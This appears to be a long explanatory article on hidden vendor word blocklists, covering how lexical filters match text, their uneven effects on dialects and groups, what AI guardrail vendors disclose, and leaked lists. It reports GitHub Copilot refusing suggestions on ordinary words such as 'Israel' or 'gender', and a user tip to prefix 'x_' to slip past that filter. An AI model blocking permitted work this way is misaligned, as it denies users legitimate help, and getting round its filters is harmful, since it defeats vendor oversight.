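# Hidden word blocklists: whose speech they remove and who can check them

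## What is a vendor-maintained blocklist, and how does it decide?

A blocklist is a list of words, phrases or patterns. When one appears in a text, the software blocks the text, masks the word or takes some other action. Chat platforms check messages against blocklists, forums check posts, and businesses that build on AI models check both the user's question and the model's answer. Many of those businesses switched on a list that came with their software. The vendor writes and updates that list, and usually keeps it private.

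People have complained since at least 1995 that these lists catch harmless speech. A newer and harder question is whether they catch the harmless speech of some groups more often, such as people who write in a minority dialect, use a slur among themselves as a greeting, or have to name a body part to describe a symptom. If only the seller can read the list, it is unclear who else could find out.

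The vendor makes the filter and decides what is on its list. The deployer is the business, school or developer that builds the filter into its own product. The user is the person whose text the filter checks, or who receives the filtered text. The speakers affected are a wider group than the users, because a filter can act on text by people who never used the product. The clearest case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a body of web text that Google built for training language models. Google removed every page in which its filter found a word from a public blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found pages about medicine, law and politics among those removed. The people who wrote those pages were not users of the filter and had no way of noticing the removal.

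A managed list is written and updated by the vendor, while a custom list is written by the deployer. Products often offer both on the same settings page. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, lets a deployer enter up to 10,000 words and short phrases and separately switch on a ready-made profanity list. A classifier is a trained model that scores a text for a category such as hate or sexual content. One message may pass through both a list and a classifier, so someone who sees only the refusal cannot tell which produced it. Microsoft's *Use blocklists*, for example, describes a prebuilt English profanity list that supplements the company's trained content filters. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) quotes Google's account of how it filtered the training data for its Gemma models as an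 example of vagueness. The account mentions "both heuristics and model-based classifiers" and gives little more detail.

### From text to verdict

Lexical matching decides only by whether a text contains a listed string, regardless of meaning, speaker or context. For example, a list whose only entry is "cat", a harmless stand-in, would match any text containing that string.

First the software normalises the text, so that simple disguises do not get past it. Most filters ignore capitalisation by default, and some do more. One open-source filter, documented on pkg.go.dev, a directory of code in the Go language, collapses repeated spaces, strips invisible zero-width characters and looks for listed words with gaps between the letters, so that "c a t" counts as "cat". Each of these steps catches more disguised words but can also cause new errors. For example, a filter that ignores all spaces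 will find an obscenity in "push it".

Next the software works out where words begin and end, and the rules for this vary. Discord's *Auto Moderation*, the technical reference for that chat platform's filter, defines a whole-word match as one with white space on both sides, so a listed "cat" does not match "cat-sitter". The original C4 code is visible in *Update files from the datasets library (from 1.9.0)* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. It looks for the listed word with any character other than the letters a to z on both sides, so "cat-sitter" does match and the page is removed. Because the C4 pattern requires a character before the word, it misses a listed word at the very start of a line. A script for Dutch text on Hugging Face uses the same method but also catches words in that position.

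The filter then compares the text with each entry. Besides whole words, it can look for beginnings, endings or any run of letters. In Discord's examples for moderators, `cat*` catches "cat-sitter", `*cat` catches "bobcat" and `*ana*` catches "bananas". An entry can also be a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* has the deployer mark each entry as a regular expression or an exact match.

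Last, the software acts. Discourse's *Watched Words Reference Guide*, written for administrators of online forums, covers most of the range:

- Blocking refuses the whole post and shows the writer an error message.
- Censoring publishes the post with black squares over the word.
- Requiring approval hides the post until a member of staff has looked at it. Twitch's *Moderators are the sword now AutoMod is the shield* (2016) announced a similar hold for live chat, in which the sender learns that moderators will review the message.
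- Replacing swaps in another word. If the administrator leaves the replacement blank, the word vanishes and the rest of the post goes up, an outcome Discourse advises against.

Other systems act without notifying the writer. C4's code drops the whole document after a single match. AWS also lets a deployer record a matched word without taking any action.

According to these manuals, Discourse does not block posts by a forum's own staff, and Discord always exempts administrators. The people who can change the filter's settings are therefore never blocked by it, and have to hear about its mistakes from others.

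### Scunthorpe and breast cancer

In 1996 Doug Blackie tried to register with AOL, then a leading American internet provider, and gave his home town as Scunthorpe, in the north of England. The registration program rejected it. As RISKS Digest (1996) retold the story, he discussed the problem with AOL's Dublin office and found that he could sign up if he spelled the town "Sconthorpe". The second to fifth letters of "Scunthorpe" spell an obscenity. Blocking an innocent word because of the letters inside it has been known as the Scunthorpe problem ever since.

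In May 2020, Twitter's pornography filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, off the site's list of trending topics for days while he dominated the news. Misspellings such as #cummnings and #dominiccummigs trended instead, according to the Guardian report quoted in Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*. Both misspellings contain "cum", so a search for those three letters would have caught them too. The blocklist entry was probably longer, possibly "cumming".

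Whole-word matching removes most errors of this kind. In the chatbot filter that *Denied words* describes, an entry for "crypto" matches "crypto!" but not "cryptography". A vendor can also keep a list of exempt words. Both remedies have drawbacks. One Discourse user complained that the filter missed the listed word "test" in a Chinese sentence, because Chinese does not put spaces between words. Another replied that ignoring spaces by default would make "ass" match "passkey". People can also get insults past whole-word matching by running words together, so moderators use wildcards, which again match innocent words such as "Scunthorpe".

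Other errors occur even when the matching is perfect. The ACLU's *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles, Finds "Buns" Acceptable but "Studs" Too Sleazy* (1995), citing the Boston Globe, reports that AOL banned the word "breast" in late 1995, then reversed itself after several days of online protest by breast cancer patients. The software had correctly matched a listed word that the patients typed, so handling word boundaries more carefully would not have helped them.

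Affection causes the same problem. Two friends who greet each other with an insult produce exactly the string that an abuser would. So do members of a group who use a reclaimed slur, which is a slur that its targets use among themselves in a neutral, friendly or proud sense. Dodge and colleagues point out that how offensive such a word is depends heavily on who says it and in what company. Neither can be determined from the string alone. *HALTT* (2026), a paper on a historical lexicon of hateful terms, has a milder version of this problem, because its raw counts of "karen" as an insult also include mentions of women called Karen.

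### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is an acceptable text that the filter blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it blocks. Suppose a forum has 10,000 messages, 100 of them abusive, and a filter blocks all 100 along with 1 percent of the other 9,900. Its false-positive rate is 1 percent, but 99 of the 199 messages it blocks, or about half, are acceptable. A vendor can correctly quote the 1 percent and a critic the half, because the first is a share of acceptable messages and the second is a share of blocked messages.

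Someone also has to decide which texts were acceptable. People disagree about this when the texts contain slurs or sexual language, and the rate is only as reliable as those decisions.

A disparate effect is a higher false-positive or removal rate for one group's speech than for another's, whether or not anyone intended it. Removal rates are easier to measure than false-positive rates because nobody has to judge whether the removed text was acceptable. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran the C4 blocklist over samples of English web pages collected in August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people it removed. The list removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. For women and men from formerly colonised countries and related minorities, the figures were 3 and 1.6 percent. A second list, drawn from a database of hate speech, removed less than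 1 percent of mentions in every group, with the highest rate for post-colonial women. The size of the effect and the group most affected therefore depend on which words are listed.

I would not read too much into those particular numbers.

These figures cover text about people, not necessarily text by them, and some of the removed sentences were presumably pornographic. A gap in removal rates shows that a list affects groups unevenly, but not that it makes more mistakes about one group. The gap is much wider by dialect. Dodge and colleagues estimate C4's removal rate at 42 percent for pages in African American English, a rule-governed variety spoken by many Black Americans, and 6.2 percent for pages in white-aligned English.

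### How a small difference in vocabulary grows

Some arithmetic helps to explain how one list can treat two groups so differently. Suppose that a fraction $r$ of the words in a group's acceptable text is on the list, and treat each word as an independent draw. A single word is then off the list with probability $1-r$, and all $n$ words of a text are off it with probability $(1-r)^n$. One listed word is enough to block the text, so the chance of a block is

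$$1-(1-r)^n$$

Suppose one in 200 of group A's words is on the list ($r$ = 0.5%), and one in 2,000 of group B's ($r$ = 0.05%). We also assume all the text is acceptable, so the results are false-positive rates.

| Length of text | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10 | 0.45 |
| 20 words | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9.6 | 8.5 |
| 100 words | 39% | 4.9% | 8.1 | 35 |
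| 500 words | 92% | 22% | 4.2 | 70 |
| 5,000 words | nearly 100% | 92% | 1.1 | 8 |

At the length of a chat message, the filter blocks about one in ten of group A's texts and one in a hundred of group B's. At 500 words, the length of a short web page, it blocks almost everything group A writes. The ratio between the two rates has fallen by more than half, so the filter might look fairer to a reader who checked only the ratio. The difference between the two rates peaks at around 510 words, then shrinks because the filter is blocking nearly everyone.

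C4's file sizes are consistent with this pattern. According to the Hugging Face figures, the blocklist cut the corpus from 393.4 million pages to 364.9 million (about 7 percent) and from 380 gigabytes to 305 (about 20 percent), so the average removed page was roughly three times as large as the average page that remained. Sexually explicit pages could also simply be longer, which may explain some of the difference.

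Words in real texts cluster, so they are not independent draws. Someone who writes "breast" once in a message about a mammogram will probably write it again, and the second use has no effect because the first has already triggered the block. For a given $r$, the formula therefore tends to overstate how many texts a group loses. If group A's listed words always came in bunches of five, the filter would block about 39 percent of its 500-word texts instead of 92 percent. Clustering may also differ between groups, which could push the ratio either way. The formula also leaves out how unevenly the losses fall within a group. A few speakers may use a listed word in every other message and lose most of what they write, while others who share their dialect hardly notice the filter.

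### Why lists persist

Vendors know about these weaknesses. Discord tells its moderators that often "it's not the word itself that causes harm, but the intent". Lists remain in use mostly because they cost almost nothing to build and run. The C4 filter is a few lines of code, and the Dutch script needed little more than a different word list. Nobody has to collect training examples or pay for a model to read each message. Filtering takes a single pass through the text, which is fast enough to stop a chat message before anyone sees it.

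Updating a blocklist is just as easy. With npm's *bad-words*, an open-source filter for JavaScript programs, a developer can add new entries in one line of code. A Discord moderator can highlight a word in a message, right-click, and add it to a rule. A new insult can be added to the list within hours of spreading, whereas a classifier may need new examples and retraining.

Lists are also predictable, which is probably the best argument for them. The same text always gives the same result, and each block can be traced to a particular word. Discourse provides a button for testing a phrase before anyone posts it. But a deployer gets the full benefit only if it can read the list. With a managed list, it can see the result but has to guess the cause. When the vendor updates that list continually, as AWS does, a message that went through last week may be blocked today even though the deployer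 has changed nothing.

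## Which products use hidden lists, and what do vendors disclose?

Some vendors tell deployers which word matched the blocklist, others report only whether there was a match, and one captioning company lets customers download its whole list. In manuals current in 2026, vendors usually explain whether a deployer can switch a list off, but they disclose much less about which words are on it and almost nothing about when those words change.

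### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service that lets businesses rent AI models and build them into their own products. Businesses can add a guardrail, a set of filters that check users' prompts and the model's answers. One of these filters is a ready-made profanity list. AWS's only description of its contents is that they follow "conventional definitions of profanity" and that the list is "continually updated". That description could fit a short list of swear words or a long one that includes slurs, anatomical terms and mild insults, and AWS does not explain whose conventions it means.

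Deployers have few controls. According to AWS's *GuardrailManagedWordsConfig*, a deployer can turn the list on or off separately for prompts and answers, and choose whether to block a match or only record it. There is no setting for exempting a word or choosing an older edition of the list. A deployer can keep using a saved, numbered version of its guardrail, but the phrase "continually updated" suggests that the words can change while the version number stays the same.

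Bedrock can, however, report which word it matched. It can return a trace, a record of what each filter found, along with its verdict. AWS's reference page for profanity matches in the trace, *GuardrailManagedWord*, lists a required field called `match`. AWS describes the field only as "The match for the managed word", but the natural reading is that it holds the word found in the text.

The deployer has to ask for this information by turning on the trace, an optional setting in AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration*. The trace goes to the deployer's software, while the user sees a message that the deployer wrote in advance. Each guardrail has one message for blocked prompts and one for blocked answers, regardless of which filter blocked them. Unless the deployer acts on the trace, a user who typed a listed word gets the same reply as a user who raised a forbidden topic.

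A deployer could also use the `match` field to exempt particular words from the list, which Bedrock's settings don't allow. The deployer would set the list to record matches without blocking, read the matched word in each trace, and use its own code to block the message unless it had exempted that word. This takes some programming but doesn't require a copy of the list.

AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three languages for the word filters, English, French and Spanish, and around 80 for the Standard version of the trained content filters. AWS warns that guardrails are "ineffective" in unsupported languages. A business whose customers write in Polish or Hindi cannot rely on the profanity list, though it can still write a custom one.

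### Microsoft's three services

Microsoft Foundry serves much the same purpose as Bedrock. Its default filters are trained classifiers, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, and deployers can add blocklists to them. Deployers can add and delete terms in their own lists, but Microsoft describes only how to select the prebuilt English profanity list. Foundry's blocklists are still in preview and work only with the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts.

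Foundry returns less detail about a match than Bedrock does. In the sample output in Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, the profanity entry has only two true-or-false fields, `detected` and `filtered`, and doesn't include the matched word. Microsoft could presumably supply the word, because the same system gives far more detail about copied code. When a model's answer matches code in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, the response can include the repository's address and licence.

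The true-or-false answer at least lets a deployer tell a match on the profanity list from a classifier's result, because hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm have their own entries. A deployer that ignores these annotations may see only a general error. In Microsoft's example, the error for a blocked prompt consists of a code and the words "The response was filtered".

Resending the text is an unreliable way to investigate. If Foundry's filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the deployer can only tell by checking the results for an error entry. So if Foundry blocks an answer on Monday and lets it through on Tuesday, that is weak evidence that Microsoft has changed the list.

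Microsoft also sells Content Safety, a separate service for checking text and images. In *Azure AI Content Safety*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, Arslan Sadiq (2025) asked whether the service came with a list for "obvious bad words". A moderator replied that Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, does not provide a default blocklist. That is correct for Content Safety but not for all of Azure, because Foundry, which is part of Azure, has one. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that Content Safety has no built-in term list and relies on trained models.

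The third service, Azure Content Moderator, gives deployers the most detail, and Microsoft is retiring it. It has a built-in list of profane terms in several languages. The sample response in Microsoft's *Text moderation concepts* includes the matched term and its position in the text, which a deployer could use to underline the word on the writer's screen. If the term came from a list the deployer created, another field identifies that list.

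Microsoft deprecated Content Moderator in February 2024 and will retire it on March 15, 2027, though older wording in Microsoft's *Content Moderator documentation* gave February 2027. The official replacement is Content Safety. A deployer that still wants a ready-made list can move to Foundry, which flags that a message contained profanity but doesn't identify the word or where it appeared.

### Google's BLOCKLIST code

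When Google's Gemini models refuse a prompt or stop partway through an answer, the response includes a code for the reason, such as BLOCKLIST. Google's *GenerateContentResponse* defines this code to mean that the answer "contains a term from a configured blocklist", or that the prompt contains a term from "the terminology blocklist". Google's *Vertex AI V1 API*, last updated in April 2026, defines it to mean that the answer "contains forbidden terms".

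It is hard to tell from this whose list it is. It is most likely Google's own, although "configured" might suggest that the deployer wrote it. Google's guide to the settings, *Safety and content filters*, describes no way to write, read or switch off such a list, and its tables of reason codes omit BLOCKLIST. In a forum thread, *finishReason `BLOCKLIST`*, a developer transcribing legal documents got the code after turning off every available safety setting and asked where to find the list, so that developer had evidently not written it. The thread concerns Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model, and Google does not indicate how often current models return the code.

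Google discloses much more about its classifiers. Its example of an answer blocked as dangerous content includes a probability score of 0.95422274 and a separate severity score, and deployers can set the threshold for blocking. Google also says it does not update these filters for a released model version. Deployers can therefore test a filter and expect the result to hold until they change models.

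For BLOCKLIST, Google's interface has a field for a readable message, but no field for the matched term, no threshold and no similar commitment about updates. Deployers get a better explanation from the classifier, even though blocklists should be easier to explain because every match comes from a particular word.

### Masked words in speech and translation

Many speech-to-text services can replace swearing with asterisks. Masking is milder than blocking, and it shows the reader where the filter acted. It is unclear whether every service uses a plain list. AssemblyAI, which sells transcription to developers, states that its filter masks only words on a fixed list. Google's *Enable the profanity filter* says only that the service will "attempt to detect profane words".

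Both companies make masking optional and leave the first letter of a masked word visible. AssemblyAI also preserves the word's length, so someone who knows the language can usually work out what was said. It does not publish its list, but it names two words it deliberately leaves off, "crap" and "damn", which gives deployers some idea of how strict the list is. It advises anyone who wants stricter filtering to add it afterwards.

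Microsoft's speech service masks profanity with asterisks by default. A deployer can choose to keep the words or remove them instead, and removal leaves no asterisks to show that anything is missing. The service also returns a "lexical form", a plainer version of the transcript that the profanity filter does not change, so a deployer can recover a masked word by comparing the two versions.

That works only for the filter the deployer controls. Microsoft also "reserves the right to mask or remove any word that is deemed ...", whether or not the deployer has turned on profanity filtering. The service does not return those words. In *list of banned or inappropriate words on speech to text*, danielllll32 (2023) asked to see the banned words, and a Microsoft moderator explained the masking options but did not supply a list. Another user, Julian (2024), reported in *Azure AI Speech content filter*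 that the service masked the German word "dick", meaning thick or fat, even though the language was set to German.

DeepL Voice, which transcribes and translates live conversation, always masks profanity with asterisks, and neither users nor a team's administrators can change this. DeepL discloses that the software sometimes masks the words next to a profane one, particularly in unspaced scripts such as Japanese, Chinese and Thai. It can also mishear a name or technical term as something offensive and mask that. DeepL adds that asterisks do not necessarily mean a participant said anything inappropriate.

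Amazon's policy varies by product. In its transcription service, the deployer writes the whole list, as described in AWS's *Using custom vocabulary filters to delete, mask, or flag words*. Amazon Translate detects profanity itself and, according to AWS's *profanity*, replaces each profane word or phrase with the same five symbols, which hides the original's length. If a deployer requests translation into several languages and one of them lacks profanity masking, the job masks nothing in any of them.

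EEG, which sells automatic captioning, maintains default profanity lists but lets customers read them. According to EEG's *Profanity Filters API Documentation*, customers can retrieve the default lists for various languages, download them as spreadsheet files and see the replacement text for each entry. They cannot edit the defaults, but they can duplicate one and edit the copy, so a broadcaster that disagreed with a single entry could delete it and keep the rest.

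### The products compared

"Not stated" means that the vendor leaves the question open in the manuals described above.

| Product | Can the deployer read the list? | Can it switch the list off? | Can it edit the list or exempt words? | Does the response name the matched term? | Are changes announced or versioned? | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock | No | Yes | No, but it can add a custom list | Yes, if the trace is on | "Continually updated"; no list version | English, French, Spanish |
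| Microsoft Foundry | No | Yes | No, but it can add custom lists | No, only true or false | Not stated | English |
| Microsoft Content Moderator (until March 2027) | No | Not stated | No, but it can add custom lists | Yes, with its position | Not stated | Several |
| Google Gemini, BLOCKLIST code | No | No setting given | No setting given | No field for it | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft speech service | No | Yes, except for words Microsoft reserves | No setting given | Unmasked word available in the lexical form, with the same exception | Not stated | Not stated |
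| Google Speech-to-Text | No | Yes; off by default | No setting given | First letter only | Not stated | Varies by language |
| AssemblyAI | No, apart from two named omissions | Yes | No, but it can filter further itself | First letter and length | Not stated | Nine, including English, Hindi and Japanese |
| DeepL Voice | No | No | No | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| EEG captioning | Yes | Yes, by not assigning a filter | Yes, in a copy | Not stated, but the customer can look it up | Not stated | Various |

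The language entries for Google's speech service and AssemblyAI come from Google's *Cloud Speech-to-Text V2 supported languages* and AssemblyAI's *Profanity Filtering*.

These vendors disclose the least about changes to their lists, and none of them offers a dated record of the words it has added and removed. EEG's customers can track changes by downloading the list every month and comparing the copies. Everyone else has to infer changes from their effects. Without such a record, a test of a hidden list describes it only as it was on the day of the test.

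### A hidden list and a hidden reason

A vendor can withhold the whole list, the word that triggered a particular block, or both. Bedrock and Content Moderator keep the list private but can return the matched word. With Foundry's profanity list and Gemini's BLOCKLIST code, users see only the general category, not the list or the matched word.

Without the whole list, a deployer cannot check it in advance. A school, for example, cannot see before term starts whether the list contains words from the biology syllabus. Outsiders also cannot count how many entries are common in one dialect and rare in another. That difference caused the gap between groups A and B in the earlier arithmetic.

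A deployer that is given the reason for a block learns about only one listed word, and only after the block. If it stores its traces, it can still learn a good deal from them, for example, that one harmless term accounts for most of its blocks. But the traces will include only the listed words that its own users have typed. If blocks on a word drove some of those users away early on, that word may rarely appear in later traces.

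Someone whose message disappeared can rephrase it or make a specific complaint if they know which word caused the block. A 5,000-word list would help them less, especially if the message contained several listed words or a classifier blocked it.

### Resold filters

Many businesses rent a chatbot platform with a built-in filter instead of dealing with the list's vendor directly. One such platform, Ingenious.ai, says on its help page *Profanity* that the list "can't be customised and may be updated without notice". Customers can switch the filter off or have it flag messages without blocking them. They can also add words through another filter, which Ingenious recommends for any word they always want to catch, but they can't exempt individual words from the built-in list.

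A customer's changes to its filter settings take effect only after someone with the right permissions publishes them, but the list can change without the customer doing anything or being told. Ingenious does not name the list's author on the page, so a customer with a complaint cannot tell whether Ingenious could correct an entry or would have to ask a supplier.

Redpanda, a data software company, is more open about this. Its *Guardrail Policy Reference* states that each policy uses Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. Customers still cannot read the profanity list, but they can learn about the three languages and the `match` field from AWS's manuals.

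Even when a vendor reports every word its filter matches, the person whose message was blocked may get no explanation. Suppose a tenant writes to a landlord's chatbot. The landlord rents the chatbot from a platform, which rents its filter from a vendor, and one of the tenant's words is on the vendor's list. The vendor may report the word to the platform, which may give the landlord either the word or only the label "profanity". The landlord then decides what the tenant sees, perhaps "Sorry, I can't help with that." If the vendor, platform or landlord leaves out the word, no one after them can recover it from the response.

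A tenant can complain to the landlord about a wrongly blocked word, but if the platform works like Ingenious, the landlord cannot exempt it. If the vendor works like AWS, the platform has no setting to exempt it either, and would have to build its own exceptions from the trace. Otherwise only the vendor can take the word off the list, and the vendor may never hear from the tenant. In the meantime, the landlord can accept the mistake, switch to flagging, or turn off the whole list.

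## What was on the lists that became public?

A landlord that cannot read the blocklist behind its chatbot can still look at some that other companies have used. Outsiders have read, decoded or partly reconstructed a few lists from a stock-photo company, a coding assistant, an advertising tool and a social network. They found obscenities and slurs, but also "sex", "liberal", "Muslim" and the name of a mosque.

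### The "Dirty, Naughty" list

Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, holds billions of keywords that users have submitted. To keep obscene keywords out of its search box's autocomplete suggestions, its engineers wrote a blocklist and published it as *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*.

They chose the entries by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" A strict list does little harm when used for search suggestions, because customers can still type "sex education" themselves. In a filter like C4's, the same entry removes entire pages that contain it.

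The list has over 400 words, according to Orr's *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, a 2023 account of how Google built C4. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* quotes "porn" and "sex" from it, along with a slur for gay men and the form of the N-word that ends in "a", which many Black speakers use among themselves. "Sex" also appears on most medical forms. The list includes "swastika", a word that history teachers need as well as neo-Nazis. "Boob" appears to be on it too, because a Python package called *Profanity filter, based on Shutterstock dictionary* lets developers print the whole list and delete entries, and its documentation uses "boob" as the example of a deletion.

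Shutterstock calls the list's contents subjective, notes that offence varies "between culture, language, and geographies", and describes its choices as a best guess. It invites readers to add words or to use the list for Scrabble. The list has versions in 28 languages, including Esperanto and Klingon. Canadian French has its own version, but English has only one, which covers speakers in Lagos, Glasgow and Atlanta.

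Google's engineers used this list to decide which web pages a language model should learn from. One of C4's creators explained why in a July 2022 interview with Orr. Nine engineers were developing T5, the model C4 was built for, and none of them was "the dataset person". They were reluctant to impose their own views of what good web content was, and Google would not have let them release their own blocklist, so they used a public one unchanged. The creator called this "the best bad option" and said the loss of text by and about marginalised people was "somewhat expected but not intended".

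This is one engineer's recollection, but it is easier to believe because it is unflattering. It also shows how a list can be reused without anyone taking responsibility for its new use. Shutterstock had decided what not to suggest to people looking for photographs, and Google's team deferred to that decision partly to avoid making its own. In Orr's account, nobody at either company considered whether a language model should see pages containing the word "sex".

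The choice affected later systems. Google used T5 in its image generator, Imagen, and C4 made up 12.5 percent of the training text for LaMDA, a later language model. The filter also missed a lot. Orr cites a Washington Post count of more than 72,000 instances of "swastika" still in C4 but does not explain why they remained. It can be hard to predict what a filter will remove even when its list and code are public.

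### Copilot and the country names

GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it came with a blocklist of 1,170 words, stored by GitHub as hashes. A hash function turns a word into a number that is impractical to turn back into the word, so anyone opening the file would see only numbers. But they could easily check a guess by hashing a likely word and looking for the result in the file.

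NYU's *Banned* names five of the decoded entries: "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Copilot would not respond to input containing a listed word or include one in its suggestions. A programmer building a menu of countries needs "Israel", "Palestine" or both, and one building a database of election results may need the other three for party names.

Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries looked more like an effort to avoid embarrassment than to protect users from offensive text. "No one wants to end up as the subject of the next viral thread," he said of companies releasing AI products. He was judging GitHub's motives from the outside, but the entries fit his reading. The five aren't insults in themselves, but they all come up in arguments that a company might want to keep its product out of.

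Blocking a topic most affects the people who live with it, even when the block covers both sides, as with "Israel" and "Palestine". A developer in Ramallah or Haifa will type one of those names far more often than a developer in Oslo, for addresses, time zones and phone codes.

NYU's account includes no explanation from GitHub, and it is unclear what has happened to the list since then. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's own site, programmers complained that Copilot stopped making suggestions in files containing the words "gender" or "sex", and they inferred that there was a blocklist. One worked in fashion, where both are ordinary categories of data. Another reported the behaviour as a bug because it was "unexpected and undocumented". A third suggested putting "x_" in front of the word, which would get past whole-word matching.

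GitHub has since described its filters in more general terms. In one explanation of how Copilot works, GitHub lists "toxic language" among five checks on each response, and a response that fails any of them is cut short or discarded. GitHub's current *Application card* mentions "content and code safety filters" and tests for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Those categories resemble the ones that trained classifiers use, but GitHub does not explain in the card's section on safety measures whether it also still uses a word list. A programmer whose suggestions stop at "Palestine" today could not tell from that page whether a word list was the cause.

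### Black Lives Matter in Google Ads

YouTube advertisers can type a phrase into Google Ads and get suggestions for related videos and channels. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, tested which phrases Google accepted. It described the results in *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) and the method in *How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021).

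Four advocacy groups proposed 175 terms related to racial and social justice. The Markup cut these to 62, dropping names, obscure terms and any term for which none of Google's first 20 suggestions were relevant. In November 2020, Google blocked 17 of the 62 completely and three partly, or 32 percent. The reporters then told Google their findings and ran the terms again.

| Phrase | November 2020 | April 2021 |
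|---|---|---|
| Black Lives Matter | Blocked | Blocked |
| White lives matter | Allowed | Blocked |
| Black power | Blocked | Blocked |
| White power | Allowed | Blocked |
| Muslim fashion | Blocked | Blocked |
| Christian fashion | Allowed | Blocked |
| Hijab fashion | Allowed | Allowed |
| Black excellence | Allowed | Blocked |
| Civil rights | Allowed | Blocked |

Google removed the contradictions by blocking both terms in each pair. It also blocked 32 more of the 62 terms, including "queer", "racial justice" and "I can't breathe", which brought the total to 52, or 84 percent. Its spokesperson, Christopher Lawton, confirmed that the company used blocklists and did not dispute the findings, but would not explain the additions.

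The 32 percent is not a reliable estimate of the share of all racial-justice language that Google blocked, because advocacy groups chose the terms and The Markup pruned them. The figure is more informative when compared with The Markup's companion investigation, which found that Google accepted more than two-thirds of a list of hate phrases. Google therefore blocked the racial-justice terms about as often as the hate phrases, a strange result for a list meant to keep advertisers away from hate.

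The matching rules also varied. Google blocked "Black power" but, at first, accepted "blackpower". It blocked "Muslim" combined with any other word. It blocked "Christian", "Jewish" and "Buddhist" on their own but accepted each with "fashion". It blocked the letters "sex" even inside a longer word, a rule that would also block "Essex". The Markup inferred that Google was choosing how strict to be with each term. That seems right, though the differences could also have arisen without planning, as different people added entries at different times.

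YouTube, which Google owns, said in a blog post, *In the news*, that it may block a term when it detects "potential for abuse", for example when one creator tries to run ads on another's channel to promote an opposing view. This worry is sensible, since someone hostile to Black Lives Matter could use the tool to find the movement's videos and run attack ads before them. But the same worry applies to Christian channels, so it does not explain why Google initially blocked "Muslim fashion" and accepted "Christian fashion". The Markup had asked whether Google had any record of people misusing the terms in this way, and Lawton did not answer.

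The harm here is also narrower than in the other cases. Google did not remove any videos, and YouTube stressed that the tool has no effect on which videos can carry ads. Advertisers lost a way to look for the videos. A marketing manager at the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's, which supports Black Lives Matter, complained that the block "handcuffs us". The block also hid some videos critical of the movement, such as one by the conservative group PragerU. Creators may have lost income, but The Markup did not measure how much.

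### The mosque and the brigade

In May 2021, during an outbreak of violence in Israel and Palestine, people searching Meta's platforms for #AlAqsa could not find posts that used the hashtag. Israeli police had entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam, during prayers on May 7, and the fighting escalated from May 10. The block became public on May 11, and Meta published the reason a day later.

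Meta commissioned BSR, a consultancy on sustainable business, to review its conduct during the crisis. BSR's September 2022 report attributes the error to a worker in Meta's outsourced services, who added #AlAqsa to a hashtag blocklist while taking terms from an updated US Treasury Department list. That list included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. BSR had access to Meta's staff and internal data, so its report is better evidence of how a word got onto a list than the other cases provide.

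BSR found unintentional bias, but no sign that Meta or its employees meant to disadvantage anyone. One cause it describes is that governments' designations of terrorist organisations focus disproportionately on people and groups that have identified as Muslim. A company that copies terms from such a list will make more of its mistakes with Muslim names, even if its staff copy every entry carefully, which Meta's staff did not do in this case.

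BSR recommended that Meta's own employees approve any keyword an outside contractor wants to add, and that Meta check the quality of new additions. Meta (2023) replied that it already did both and was "not aware of any subsequent comparable issues or errors". In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented and added nothing about blocklists. Meta's reply offers some reassurance, but the company discovered the first error when people reported that a famous hashtag had vanished during a war. An error affecting a less famous term, such as the name of a village mosque, could go unreported for years.

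Both recommendations apply to new additions. Neither would require anyone to reread the entries already on the list.

### How entries are chosen

Much of what is on these lists was copied from other lists, and the copying continues. *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2* is an unofficial successor to Shutterstock's list, which it describes as no longer maintained. It merges that list with other profanity lists from around the web, many of them also abandoned, and contains more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. Its compilers ask native speakers to review the result. Until that happens, the new list keeps any mistakes from the old ones, and a developer who downloads it cannot easily tell who originally chose to include a word or why.

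Copied lists also carry one country's sense of offence into others. After some of Apple's on-device filter files became public in 2025, a commenter on the forum Tildes noticed that a Danish list repeated American racial terms in translation. One of the programmers who complained about Copilot similarly called its banned words "an American bias". These are two remarks, not a study, but the pattern is plausible because translating a list is much less work than finding out what offends people in Denmark. A list made this way blocks words that are harmless in Danish and misses insults that Danes use.

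Lists that developers write themselves can be just as haphazard. *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023) examines AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used the language model GPT-2. The game replaced any of 114 listed words with asterisks unless the player switched off the filter. Book-length dictionaries of swearing suggest how much a list of 114 words leaves out, and this one omitted "goddamned". The same study describes a site that invents words and screens them against 5,763,399 entries, but "bastardistic" still got through. The task of spotting offensive words doesn't seem to determine how long a list should be.

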